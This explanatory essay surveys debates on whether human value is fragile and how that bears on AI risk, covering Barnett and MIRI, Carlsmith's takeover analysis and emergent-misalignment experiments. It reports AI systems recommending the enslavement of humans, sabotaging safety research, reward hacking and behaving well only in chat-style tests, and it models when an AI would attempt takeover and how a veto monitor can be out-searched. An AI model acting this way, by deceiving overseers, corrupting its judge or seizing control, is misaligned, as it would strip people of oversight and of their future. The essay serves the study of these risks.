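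The main question is therefore whether their conditions hold in reality. In their illustration, nearly all outcomes are worth about zero, with occasional spikes for the good and bad ones. That seems right for arrangements of matter in general. It is less clearly right for the outcomes an AI would aim at if it had learned its objective from a great many human choices, since those choices might already exclude most of the worthless outcomes. Marklund and colleagues would reply that human choices contain too little information to exclude enough of them. Their result also covers only fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, so it doesn't apply to an AI that imitates what people do or whose objective people keep revising.

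## 2023 to 2026: what language models' knowledge of human values shows

Marklund and colleagues assume that human preferences are too complex for anyone to write down exactly. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model, had learned enough from a vast amount of human text that nobody had to write them down for it. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant even when they worded a request badly. Some people thought this refuted Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump. MIRI's researchers replied that they had expected trouble getting an AI to care about what people want, not trouble getting it to understand.

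Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (LessWrong, 2023) that this exchange missed the question of whether people can specify what they value, which is distinct from whether an AI understands those values and whether it cares about them.

### A usable specification

Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. His concern is value identification, MIRI's term for the problem of telling an AI which outcomes are valuable. Solving it would produce a function that takes a description of any outcome and reliably returns how good that outcome is. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or not answer when people question it.

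GPT-4 can answer questions about whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thinks it is probably on the way to answering them about as well as humans do. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a more advanced model whether an outcome was good and use its reply as a human value function. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Barnett argues that MIRI expected it to be hard to specify human values, as well as to get an AI to pursue them. Arbital gives complexity of value as a central difficulty for value identification. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares's first explanation was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about, and he presented choosing an objective and getting an AI to pursue it as separate jobs. Barnett considers GPT-4 evidence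 that specifying values is easier than MIRI thought. In his view, complexity of value mainly shows that an AI has to learn human values, because nobody can program them in from scratch.

MIRI's old papers give some support to both sides. In an early abstract for *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which is the difficulty Barnett describes. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, quotes another version, according to which even a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

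### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky answered that getting something into an AI's predictions is very different from getting it into the AI's preferences. He said that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values makes the already difficult job of getting them into an AI's preferences harder and more dangerous. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be used in such a machine but wouldn't solve the problem that prevents anyone from building it.

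Barnett objected that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was answering. In 2024 he restated his argument that if people have a function that rates outcomes, an AI only has to care about maximising that function. He argued that pointing to the function is simple, however complicated the calculations inside it are.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to take some physical form. If that form is a person pressing a button, the AI may learn that it can drug the person or take over the button. Barnett was more optimistic that the people supervising an AI could stay in control. He thought evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and that people could use non-agent tools to help check an AI. They were now arguing about whether an AI would corrupt its judge. That is a Goodhart problem, and it would arise even if human values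 were simple.

Bensinger asked what problem the new function was supposed to solve, since an AI could already ask a human. Another participant pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program. Someone replied that a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, while a language model built into the AI could use everything the AI knows to judge each step. The language model would be more convenient, but this would not make the model's judgement any better than that of the person on the phone.

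Soares thought that human-level judgement was the wrong standard, because knowing what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre does not settle which distant and very strange futures are worth creating. He thought that people's values about such futures depend mostly on how people reflect and resolve their internal conflicts, and that subtle flaws in a model's picture of human reflection could lead to large differences in what the model ends up pursuing. He also recalled predicting, around the end of 2021, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions.

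Barnett considers this standard unreasonable. Yudkowsky's 2007 story is about capturing the judgements that the owner's brain would make, and Barnett sees no sign in it of an ideal morality beyond ordinary people's reach. That reading is fair, but the Pump searches every future it can reach, so the rule has to match the owner's judgement even about futures the owner has never imagined. Good answers to everyday questions do little to test that match.

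Barnett asked for a prediction of something that people could do and models could not. Soares replied, with reservations, that he did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data up to 1990, to think of having a superintelligence work out what people would want on reflection. He admitted that this was only an indirect test, because even a model that came up with the idea might give a poor account of what people would want.

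### Complexity without fragility

One participant argued that complexity of value is part of why value is fragile. Barnett answered that MIRI had listed complexity of value and fragility of value separately among its five theses, and that reading one as merely part of the other would be unnatural.

If complexity and fragility are separate claims, GPT-4 could be evidence against MIRI's expectations about describing values but not against fragility. One reader, summarising Barnett's post, concluded that MIRI appeared to have been wrong about both the complexity and the fragility of human values. Barnett largely accepted the summary, but replied that he was saying nothing about fragility, which still seemed true to him from some points of view. For example, an AI with every human value except an objection to murder could be catastrophic.

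The same reader used a thought experiment to explain the evidence about complexity. Suppose someone in 2000 had learned that a 100-line program specified human values perfectly. They should have concluded that human values are fairly simple. In 2023 the nearest thing to that program was some part of GPT-4, which must be smaller than the whole model because GPT-4 also contains a lot of knowledge unrelated to values. Barnett said that this was not his main point, and that it mattered more that people now had an explicit description of human values they could easily use.

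Bensinger granted that GPT-4 is some evidence about how complex human values are, but thought it set only a very loose limit, because GPT-4 can learn many complicated things. Another commenter estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times larger than the human genome. Yudkowsky had traced human values to natural selection, which works through genes, so on this view human values should be much less complicated than the genome. We should then expect GPT-4 to have room for them, though it would be surprising if a model much smaller than the genome could represent them accurately.

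The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. That is a generous upper limit for a description of human values, which are supposed to be simple on this view, and it may still be too low. Genes build a brain that learns many of its values from other people, so a full description of what an adult wants may have to include some of what that adult has learned. Even a description a thousandth as long as the genome would take up about 750 kilobytes, roughly the text of one long book. These figures are consistent with the claim that human values have no short description.

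The length that matters for training may instead be how much more information it takes to pick out a goal once an AI already has a detailed picture of the world, as one commenter argued. An AI that knows a lot about people may need only a few extra bits to pick out "what people value". But it may also need only a few to pick out "what people approve of", and training could favour whichever goal is simpler.

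Suppose human values and approval fit the training data equally well as goals, and each extra bit needed to pick out a goal halves the chance that training will produce it. If human values take 40 extra bits and approval takes 30, approval is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. If the AI then learns more about the world and the figures fall to 20 and 10, human values become much easier to pick out, but approval is still about 1,000 times as likely. Greater understanding helps here only if it makes the intended goal easier to pick out relative to competing goals.

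### Four questions about a model's judgement

People can ask four different questions about a language model that gives good moral answers.

| Question | Claim it bears on | What the evidence shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model predict human judgements? | Complexity of value | It often can in ordinary cases, which limits how long a fairly good description needs to be |
| Can its judgement serve as an objective? | Complexity of value, as an obstacle to specifying a goal | It can, at roughly the quality of the judgements people already give |
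| Does that objective survive strong optimisation? | Goodhart's law, and value fragility if the failure is very costly | Reward models often do not, even in limited experiments with text |
| Does the model act on it? | Orthogonality thesis | Usually, but a little extra training can change this |

The evidence is strongest on prediction. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), from the AI safety organisation FAR AI, covers both clear and ambiguous cases. Most models chose the common-sense option of stopping for a pedestrian on the road. Most were uncertain about whether to tell a white lie, though a few large proprietary models shared clear preferences. People disagree about white lies too, so models have no single human answer to match, and their uncertainty is not a failure.

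Scientific American reported on a harder test, in which GPT-4 gave advice in the style of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes a newspaper column on ethics. The dilemmas were new to GPT-4, although it had been trained on many of his earlier columns. University students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online rated the advice, and the researchers found "no significant difference" between how valuable they thought GPT-4's advice was and how valuable they thought Appiah's was. This is impressive, but it measures readers' opinions of the advice, and an objective that rewarded advice for impressing readers would be a proxy for good advice.

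Developers can also turn a model's judgements into an objective, for example by using its ratings as rewards in training. *Alignment is proven tractable*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that much of the case for AI risk assumed nobody could convey their values to a computer, and that this is no longer true. It calls the problem tractable but not yet solved. That conclusion is reasonable about conveying values, but it doesn't cover how reliable an AI's judgements remain when another AI searches for ways to score well on them, or whether an AI will keep acting on those judgements.

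Knowledge of human values helps least under strong optimisation. In the experiments on reward models, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Grace's comparison with learned faces does not remove this worry because, as one commenter on Barnett's post argued, giving every strange image an accurate score is much harder than producing ordinary faces. In *Fragility of Value vs LLMs*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant suggested that a language model's picture of human values could be a first guess for an AI that goes on learning, but conceded that this picture is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

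An AI's safety also depends on what it can do. Another commenter suggested that the same AI with the same goal might be safe as a chatbot but dangerous as a robot. A robot can reach many more outcomes, so it has more chances to find one that its goal overrates. In Turner and Wentworth's formula, the set of reachable outcomes grows while V and U stay the same. A test that allows only written answers will miss errors in how the goal rates outcomes that only the robot can reach.

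The dispute over whether models act on what they know is partly about words. Yudkowsky had treated GPT-4's moral answers as predictions. A critic asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another pointed out that for a chatbot, predicting a helpful reply and giving one are much the same thing. A third participant accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they would still do so when they became more powerful. This person would be more optimistic if developers could, without adding filters, make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions).

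Bensinger gave a general reason to expect an AI's knowledge to improve faster than its motives. False beliefs tend to make its predictions worse, but an AI that cares less about people can predict the economy just as well. He added that acquiring half of human values puts an AI under no extra pressure to acquire the rest. A commenter disagreed, arguing that developers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad predictions and can make each correction finer than the last. For example, they can teach an AI not to lie, then teach it that lying to Nazis is acceptable. This is a good answer as long as people can recognise the bad behaviour, but it does not help with an AI that behaves well only because it knows it is in training.

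### Understanding neither removes fragility nor makes it decisive

Value can be fragile even if models understand human values, because their understanding doesn't change how much value is lost when a good is missing. In the two-good model from earlier, suppose value is √(ab) and every AI can state this formula and calculate it perfectly. An AI that cares only about a will still put all the resources into a, which makes the value zero.

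A model's understanding of human values may still make such an AI less likely. If developers use the model's judgements in training, they may leave out fewer goods and define the rest in a way that is closer to what people mean. The expected loss would then fall because errors would be smaller or rarer, though an error of a given size would do as much harm as before.

The opposite argument is that value is so fragile that an AI's understanding of it is worthless. Some of MIRI's remarks come close to this. Soares, for example, thinks the future would go badly if a very powerful AI pursued GPT-4's rough concept of what is moral. But he is predicting the result of extreme optimisation for that concept, and people can use a model's judgement in other ways.

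Suppose a language model can veto an AI's plans, and the AI has 1,000 plans to choose from, 10 of which are disastrous. The model approves every harmless plan and has a 99% chance of rejecting each disastrous one, independently of the others. If the AI picks at random from the approved plans, the chance of disaster falls from 1% to about 0.01%. If the AI deliberately looks for a disastrous plan and takes any that is approved, the chance falls from 100% to about 10%. But if it can come up with 1,000 disastrous plans instead of 10, at least one will almost certainly be approved. The model's understanding is the same in each case, but its usefulness depends on how hard the AI searches for plans that the model wrongly approves.

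An AI might also apply its understanding to its own choices. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that much of the safety an AI's motives provide will come from the AI rejecting options for going rogue, such as escaping human control. An AI could do this without human-like concepts or wanting the same long-term future as people, as long as it reliably refused whenever such an option actually came up. This is a lower standard than having a goal that remains good under unlimited optimisation. Like Byrnes's suggestion of an AI that asks permission, this approach changes the dynamics.

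### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed how easily training can change whether a model acts on what it knows. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

Betley and colleagues then asked the model about subjects other than programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers recommended that AIs enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in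 as many as 50% of cases.

The flawed code was not enough to produce the effect. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but behaved well elsewhere. It seems to have mattered whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving someone. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. It could therefore still distinguish acceptable answers from terrible ones, but which kind it gave depended on a detail of the prompt that had nothing to do with ethics.

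Later studies found the effect with other kinds of data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) linked the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to kinds of character, including a toxic one. It also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

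In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage AI safety research in 12% of trials. After standard safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Good answers to moral questions would therefore have been misleading evidence of how it acted.

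### From training to motives, and from motives to outcomes

In these experiments, a small and narrow change in training had broad and harmful effects. This emergent misalignment is evidence that the motives an AI gets from training can be very sensitive to that training. It could easily be mistaken for proof that value is fragile, but value fragility is a claim about how an AI's motives, given the dynamics, lead to outcomes.

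Fine-tuning on insecure code was a small change to the data, but a model that recommends enslaving humans has changed a lot. If such a model took power and ruined the future, that would show only that motives far from human ones can lead to terrible results, which even someone who thinks value is very robust would expect.

The earlier allocation models illustrate the difference. Suppose value adds up over 1,000 goods, and a small gap in the training data makes an agent ignore 900 of them. The agent keeps only 32% of the possible value, whereas it would have lost only 2.5% by ignoring 50 goods. Now suppose value is √(ab), and the same gap makes an agent ignore only b, so it keeps none of the value. Developers could prevent most of the loss in the first case by making training less sensitive to such gaps, but in the second, training might already be so steady that the agent misses only one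 good, and they would still lose everything.

The experiments suggest that many good and bad traits are connected inside a model, so that training on one changes others. This may make less likely one classic story about fragility, in which an AI has nearly every human value but lacks an important one. It is also some evidence against Bensinger's view that half of human values gives an AI no push towards the rest. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that such connections are a good sign for relatively weak AIs.

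The page then argues that this matters little for superintelligence. It says the direction inside the AI that corresponds to "goodness" probably isn't real goodness, because many things usually accompany real goodness but sometimes occur without it. This is a Goodhart argument, and the experiments do not answer it. They tested for traits such as cruelty and deceit, which people often write about as parts of a bad character, but not whether a kind and honest model would also want future minds to be conscious, or would see anything wrong with repeating one experience forever.

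None of these experiments measured how much value the world would lose if a model's motive were slightly wrong. The sabotage experiment came closest, because the model acted on something outside the conversation, but the researchers controlled its surroundings and could stop it. The main work from 2026 on how motives affect outcomes consists of mathematical models, such as those by Marklund and colleagues and by Cross and colleagues, whose conclusions depend on their assumptions about powerful agents.

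Soares has used the word "fragile" in a way that covers both links. He suspects that even if an AI started with drives fairly close to human ones, the best future it could reach would not be good by human standards, partly because small differences in its initial drives could become large once it had reflected on them. In that case, the motives that finally shaped the future would be far from human ones, so the loss would not show what a small difference in final motives does. Emergent misalignment makes it somewhat more believable that a small initial change could lead to a large shift in an AI's motives. But researchers chose the examples that caused the shifts in these experiments, and an AI that examines its own values might change them much less, or in quite different ways.

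## 2024 to 2026: fragility between people, among many agents and in the case for AI takeover

People also start out with slightly different drives and change their values as they think about them. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asked why, if a small initial difference could lead an AI to a future that people would find worthless, the same would not happen between two people. He noted that extremal Goodhart, the closest thing he knew to a formal argument for value fragility, sets no limit on the differences it covers. The argument predicts that the outcome an extreme optimiser chooses will be no better, judged by slightly different values, than one picked at random, and it is not specific to AI.

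Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or one where everybody lived in an experience machine. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay treats both futures as almost worthless. If the friends still held these views on reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards paperclip maximisers.

Moral theories provide more examples. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compared them to train lines that share a long stretch of track and then split. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But he suggested that taking utilitarianism to extremes would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while taking religious morality to extremes would mean having people sing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical utilitarians, who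 want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, also agree on much with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would aim for universal bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty universe.

By the 2ε bound, two people whose scores are close for every reachable future lose little by letting each other choose. A hedonist might give the future of endlessly repeated bliss 100 and Yudkowsky might give it 0, so by this measure their values are far apart, even if they would agree about almost every decision they face this year. These examples therefore show that people who behave similarly can have very different values, but not that a small difference in values is disastrous.

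Carlsmith also follows the argument to an absurd conclusion. If any difference in values is fatal, you could trust only a dictator with exactly your values. You could not even trust yourself next year, because reading a book or falling in love might have changed your values slightly. Carlsmith thinks instead that a great many people would do much better with the future than a paperclip maximiser. He says that anyone who relies on the general argument has to explain where it stops applying.

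### What might exempt people

People have similar bodies, genes and brains, and most grow up among other people. This makes their values more alike than a human's and an AI's are likely to be. Carlsmith accepts this but says nobody has shown that people are similar enough. Classical and negative utilitarians share all these similarities, and often have the same friends and read the same blogs, yet they want opposite futures.

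Another possibility is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It also fits badly with MIRI researchers' view that experience corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals. Soares expects the first AIs to be a mess of drives whose eventual goals depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Human minds seem to fit that description too. This part of the dispute is about orthogonality, because if greater understanding improved goals, both people and AIs might converge.

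People's wishes for themselves and their families seem an even clearer source of conflict, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. But satisfying those wishes might take fairly few resources. Once Bob and Sally each had all they could use, they could decide what happened to the rest of the universe based on their more impartial values. Carlsmith replies that if having wants that are easy to satisfy protects people from one another, developers could try to build AIs with such wants too.

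The exemption Carlsmith stresses most is the balance of power. Laws, rivals and the difficulty of overpowering everyone else have so far prevented any one person from taking control of everything, so nobody's values have been tested with that much power. The balance of power doesn't change how much value a dictator with slightly different values would destroy, but it does change the dynamics, in the terms of Turner's definition. Much of the danger from AI would then come from its ability to upset the balance, and Carlsmith thinks it might well do so.

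### Value fragility and reflection

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values on reflection are slightly different, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be quite low in value according to the other's. Unlike Turner's definition, this one makes extreme optimisation part of the claim. It also lets any agent's values serve as the standard, not only human ones.

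The claim he calls "extremely non-convergent reflection" concerns an earlier stage. According to this claim, if two agents' present preferences and moral convictions differ slightly, the values they would endorse on reflection will also differ at least somewhat.

Two of the earlier models show that whether reflection converges doesn't determine whether value is fragile. Suppose reflection leads everyone with a roughly human mind to value √(ab), whatever they wanted before. Reflection then converges, but value is still fragile, because an agent that ended up caring only about a would produce an outcome with no value by everyone else's standards. Now suppose reflection leads Ben to care about 1,000 goods whose values add up and Anna to care about only 950 of them. Reflection has not converged, but if Anna took over, Ben would still get 97.5% of the value he could have had.

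If both claims are true, a person should expect almost anyone else's ideal future to be nearly worthless. Carlsmith doubts this. His best guess is that small variations on a single person would often reach the same values on reflection. He also would not be surprised if the futures that various other people would choose on reflection were "pretty great". He offers these as intuitions and asks for more rigorous work.

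Fragility can also be one-sided. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied by a paperclip maximiser's future, but the maximiser would be very disappointed by a future with only one paperclip. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would not much mind a universe of paperclips, because paperclips don't suffer. In the model with two goods, suppose Anna values √(ab) and Ben values only a. Ben, if in charge, would spend all the resources on a, which leaves Anna with nothing. Anna would divide them equally between the two goods, so Ben would still get half of what he could have had.

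### What extreme optimisation adds

Carlsmith argues that paperclips are a misleading example, because a paperclip maximiser's values are more than slightly different from human ones. Even a modest effort to make paperclips produces little that people value, so the example makes it seem that value can be lost without extreme optimisation. He suggests instead imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three.

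Suppose this AI's concept of honesty permits a little more flattery than ours does. When it helps someone edit a job application, the result will probably be much the same as if its concept were correct. If it redesigned a whole society to be as honest as possible by its own standard, it might find arrangements that people would consider deeply dishonest. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much optimisation, and in which situations, would make such an AI diverge radically from one with the right concepts. Such a divergence would be an extremal Goodhart failure, so this part of the argument depends on Goodhart's law.

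An AI could be extremely intelligent without optimising in this way. In the usual story, the AI maximises a utility function, cares only about outcomes, always wants more, and cares about the distant future as much as the present. Carlsmith regards each of these as a further hypothesis. An AI that also cared about how it treated people, or whose wants were easy to satisfy, might never do the kind of search the argument requires.

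People with superintelligent helpers might optimise just as hard for their own values. Carlsmith wonders whether they could choose not to, but notes that calling a future less optimised by your own standards seems to be the same as calling it worse.

### Narrow targets and slight errors

In their 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely people are to reach a future worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily at any one time, free to do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. War has ended, Earth is a natural paradise, and very few animals suffer. They argue that on most plausible moral views even this future could fall far short of the best feasible one.

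Part of the shortfall comes from size. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because people could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. A society could therefore fall short just by staying in its own galaxy, even if its concepts of happiness and honesty were sound. A future that achieves a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as hollow, since our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction even with all its pain removed.

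Their list of possible moral mistakes is more directly relevant to fragility between people. Some philosophers think wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, some think it consists of getting what one wants, and others think it includes things such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not one enjoys them. Acting on any of these theories today would lead to similar choices, because health, education and money are useful on all of them. But a civilisation that can design new minds could create beings that live in bliss but have no friends and know nothing. This would be a triumph on the first theory but would lack almost everything of value on the third.

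People who disagree about how to value populations can disagree about whether the same future is good or bad. Suppose a trillion people each have a wellbeing of 5. If the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, these people add 5 trillion. Some philosophers instead count only wellbeing above a critical level and subtract any shortfall. If that level is 10, the same people subtract 5 trillion. These moral views differ significantly, so the example supports the worry about other people's ideal futures more than the claim that slight differences are ruinous.

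Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how narrow the target is by supposing that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a moral view "fussy" if hardly any of the futures that might then result are worth at least half as much as the best. A view can be fussy even if value is robust to small errors. Suppose that, in the additive model with 1,000 goods, the people in charge care about only one good in nearly all likely futures. Each of those futures achieves about 3% of the maximum, so the target is narrow, even though an agent that ignored only a few goods would lose very little.

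The essay therefore relies on a claim related to value fragility, that most value is easy to miss. This claim doesn't need Goodhart's law or orthogonality. It doesn't strictly need complexity either, since a hedonist with a one-line theory of value could still think that hardly any use of a galaxy comes close to the most pleasant one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that modelling value as a product of factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures worse than nothing. The objection is fair, and in such futures a mistake could lose more than the best future's entire value.

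### Many agents with different values

Carlsmith defines multipolar value fragility as the claim that if a large number of agents optimise the future intensely, and their values on reflection all differ at least slightly from another agent's, the future will by default have very low value for that other agent. This claim contradicts what people often expect, which is that value will be less fragile in a multipolar future, where many agents with different values shape events and none is dominant.

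One argument for this claim is that sophisticated agents would bargain until they acted like a single agent with a compromise goal, and that goal would be slightly wrong, like any other. Another argument is that they would divide the universe and each optimise their own part. If one fills its galaxies with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, someone who values none of these is no better off than if paperclips were everywhere.

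The model with two goods is a counterexample to the general claim. Suppose agents that want only diamonds own half of the resources, and agents that want only gold own the other half. Neither group cares about the balance between the two goods, but someone who values √(ab) gets the best possible future. Either group alone would have produced nothing of value to that person. Bargaining need not change this result, because neither group has reason to accept less than it could produce by itself. How well a multipolar future turns out therefore depends on what the agents want and what they leave out, not just on how many there are.

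Replying to Carlsmith's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested several reasons why having many agents might help. If one mind overlooks something important, another may notice it. Agents that depend on one another also have reasons to reward considerate behaviour and punish the opposite. He concluded that value might be "kind of fragile" rather than extremely fragile, so that having several chances to get things right would help a lot. The argument about rewards and punishments depends on a rough balance of power, since those incentives give little protection to someone too weak to reward or punish anybody.

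Barnett's reply to the same essay compared one selfish person with the rest of humanity. The others have different values and are together billions of times more powerful, so they could easily kill this person and take everything he or she owns. They usually don't, because of laws, moral norms and respect for other people, and the selfish person can live fairly well. Barnett hopes that misaligned AIs would likewise leave people alone and let them keep enough resources for an acceptable life.

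This is a good reason to doubt that a difference in values must lead to disaster, but it is not quite an argument about having many agents. A single ruler who respected other people's autonomy would also leave the selfish person alone, and having a thousand agents might not protect that person if none of them had this respect. If agents want others to control a share of the future, their other values can differ a lot without much harm to anyone. The outcome then depends heavily on whether agents have this one value and keep it when they reflect on their values.

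A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* made a related argument about population growth. Every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. If this were bad in itself, each person would have a selfish reason to prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, but the commenter doubted that they do. The comparison works because people gain so much from one another's work and ideas. The commenter accepted that the comparison might fail for AIs that were warlike or united against humans. Carlsmith sympathises with the more general worry that people will probably fare badly if nearly all power belongs to agents who are indifferent to them and gain nothing by trading with them.

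Trade might help people reach even a narrow target. In the essay that follows *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought suggests that a minority who care about what is truly best could bargain for it, for example by giving up their share of Earth in return for distant galaxies that nobody else has plans for. But the same freedom to bargain would let an agent demand concessions by threatening to create whatever the others most want to prevent.

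### From fragility to takeover

The fragility of human value is about how much people would lose if an AI with slightly wrong values controlled the future. It doesn't establish that the AI would try to take control, though people sometimes argue that it does. Carlsmith distinguishes three roles that fragility might play in the case for AI risk.

Value fragility is most naturally used to predict what happens after a takeover. If an AI already rules the world and optimises it extremely hard for slightly wrong values, fragility is a reason to expect a future that people would find almost worthless. Yudkowsky's original essay fits this situation best.

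When taking over is extremely easy, fragility matters much less to whether an AI will do it. Suppose an AI expects to get 99% of its potential value if people stay in control. If it is almost certain to succeed and loses nothing by trying, it may still take over for the last 1%. It also has so many ways to take over that it will probably find one that breaks none of its own rules.

This reasoning applies even to an AI whose values match human values exactly, because it might expect people to make mistakes that it could avoid. Yudkowsky has described such an AI, called a Sovereign, which would run the galaxies without letting anybody stop it. Fragility here helps to predict whether a takeover would be good or bad for people, but not whether it would happen. The prediction of takeover relies mainly on the convergent instrumental goals thesis from MIRI's list, that agents with almost any long-term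 goal have a use for more power. AIs that object to takeover itself, perhaps because they consider it unfair or illegitimate, are an exception.

When takeover is difficult, the AI has to compare a risky attempt with what it would get under human control. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 points to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. The AI may also dislike what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or hurting people. The last column assumes that this lowers its score by 5 points whether or not it succeeds.

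| Value to the AI of a future that people control | Chance of success needed | Chance needed if the methods cost 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | Over 99% | Never worth trying |
| 50 | Over 50% | Over 55% |
| 1 | Over 1% | Over 6% |

Fragility matters here, but by the standard of the AI's values rather than human ones. If people's ideal future would be nearly worthless to the AI, the AI is in the last row, and even a desperate gamble looks attractive to it. Carlsmith thinks this picture partly explains why many people expect humans and AIs to be enemies by default, with almost everything at stake for both sides. He finds it strange to imagine AIs reasoning in such philosophical terms, but he expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to recognise fragility if it is real.

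Fragility need not be mutual. A future controlled by an AI can be worthless to people even when a future controlled by people still has value to the AI. An AI that values only a gets half of its potential value when people divide the resources equally. It would attempt a takeover only if its odds of success were better than even, although people would lose everything if it succeeded. The classic examples of AIs that lack one human value may be like this, since the AI still wants many of the things that people would create anyway.

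### Making human control acceptable to an AI

An AI whose values can be mostly satisfied with few resources has less reason to take risks. Suppose an AI with x galaxies gets a value of x/(1 + x). With 99 galaxies it already has 99% of the most it could get, and 99 galaxies are about one 200-millionth of those within reach. People could give it that many and hardly notice. If the value it gets instead grew in proportion to the number of galaxies, the same gift would give it almost none of the value it could get.

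Some unintended AI motives may take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score. Developers could give it that score as long as they had not caught it behaving dangerously. The post sets other conditions, including that this should not make the AI much less useful or risk giving it more ambitious goals.

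Carlsmith also suggests that people could promise AIs a share of the future, or care about how things go by the AIs' own standards. Either would increase what an AI expected to get without a takeover. The promises would have to be credible, and a small share would not satisfy an AI that wants much more. Good intentions may also have no effect when they compete with other priorities, as when someone wishes ants well but never does anything for them.

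Needing allies would also make a takeover less attractive. If ten AIs had to work together and divide the resources equally, an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would get only 10 points from success instead of 100. It would then prefer human control whenever that was worth more than 10 points to it, even if the takeover was certain to succeed.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against expecting AIs to be satisfied. If an AI has a huge mix of complicated preferences, they write, "at least one is likely to be open-ended". The AI will then always be able to satisfy that preference slightly better with a little more matter and energy. This argument depends on the AI's preferences being complex, so it would work just as well if human values were simple.

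In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith accepts that an open-ended preference would give an AI some reason to take over. But the AI might still decide against it if it disliked the necessary methods or feared the consequences of failure. In the first row of the table, the AI could gain one point by taking over, and a loss of 5 points is enough to stop it. The argument in the book is much stronger if takeover is so easy that the AI loses nothing by it.

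### Motives that do not have to be exactly right

Yudkowsky has said that the book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis". *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* quotes his explanation, which is that current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music or freedom. He expects an AI whose goals are roughly right in training, but whose ideal outcome outside training is very different from what its developers hoped for.

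The book's case therefore depends more on orthogonality and a Goodhart-like failure outside training than on fragility to small changes. Someone who thinks value is robust to small changes could still accept the book's conclusion if the AI's goal ends up far from human values. Orthogonality is necessary because the AI might otherwise correct its goal as it became more intelligent.

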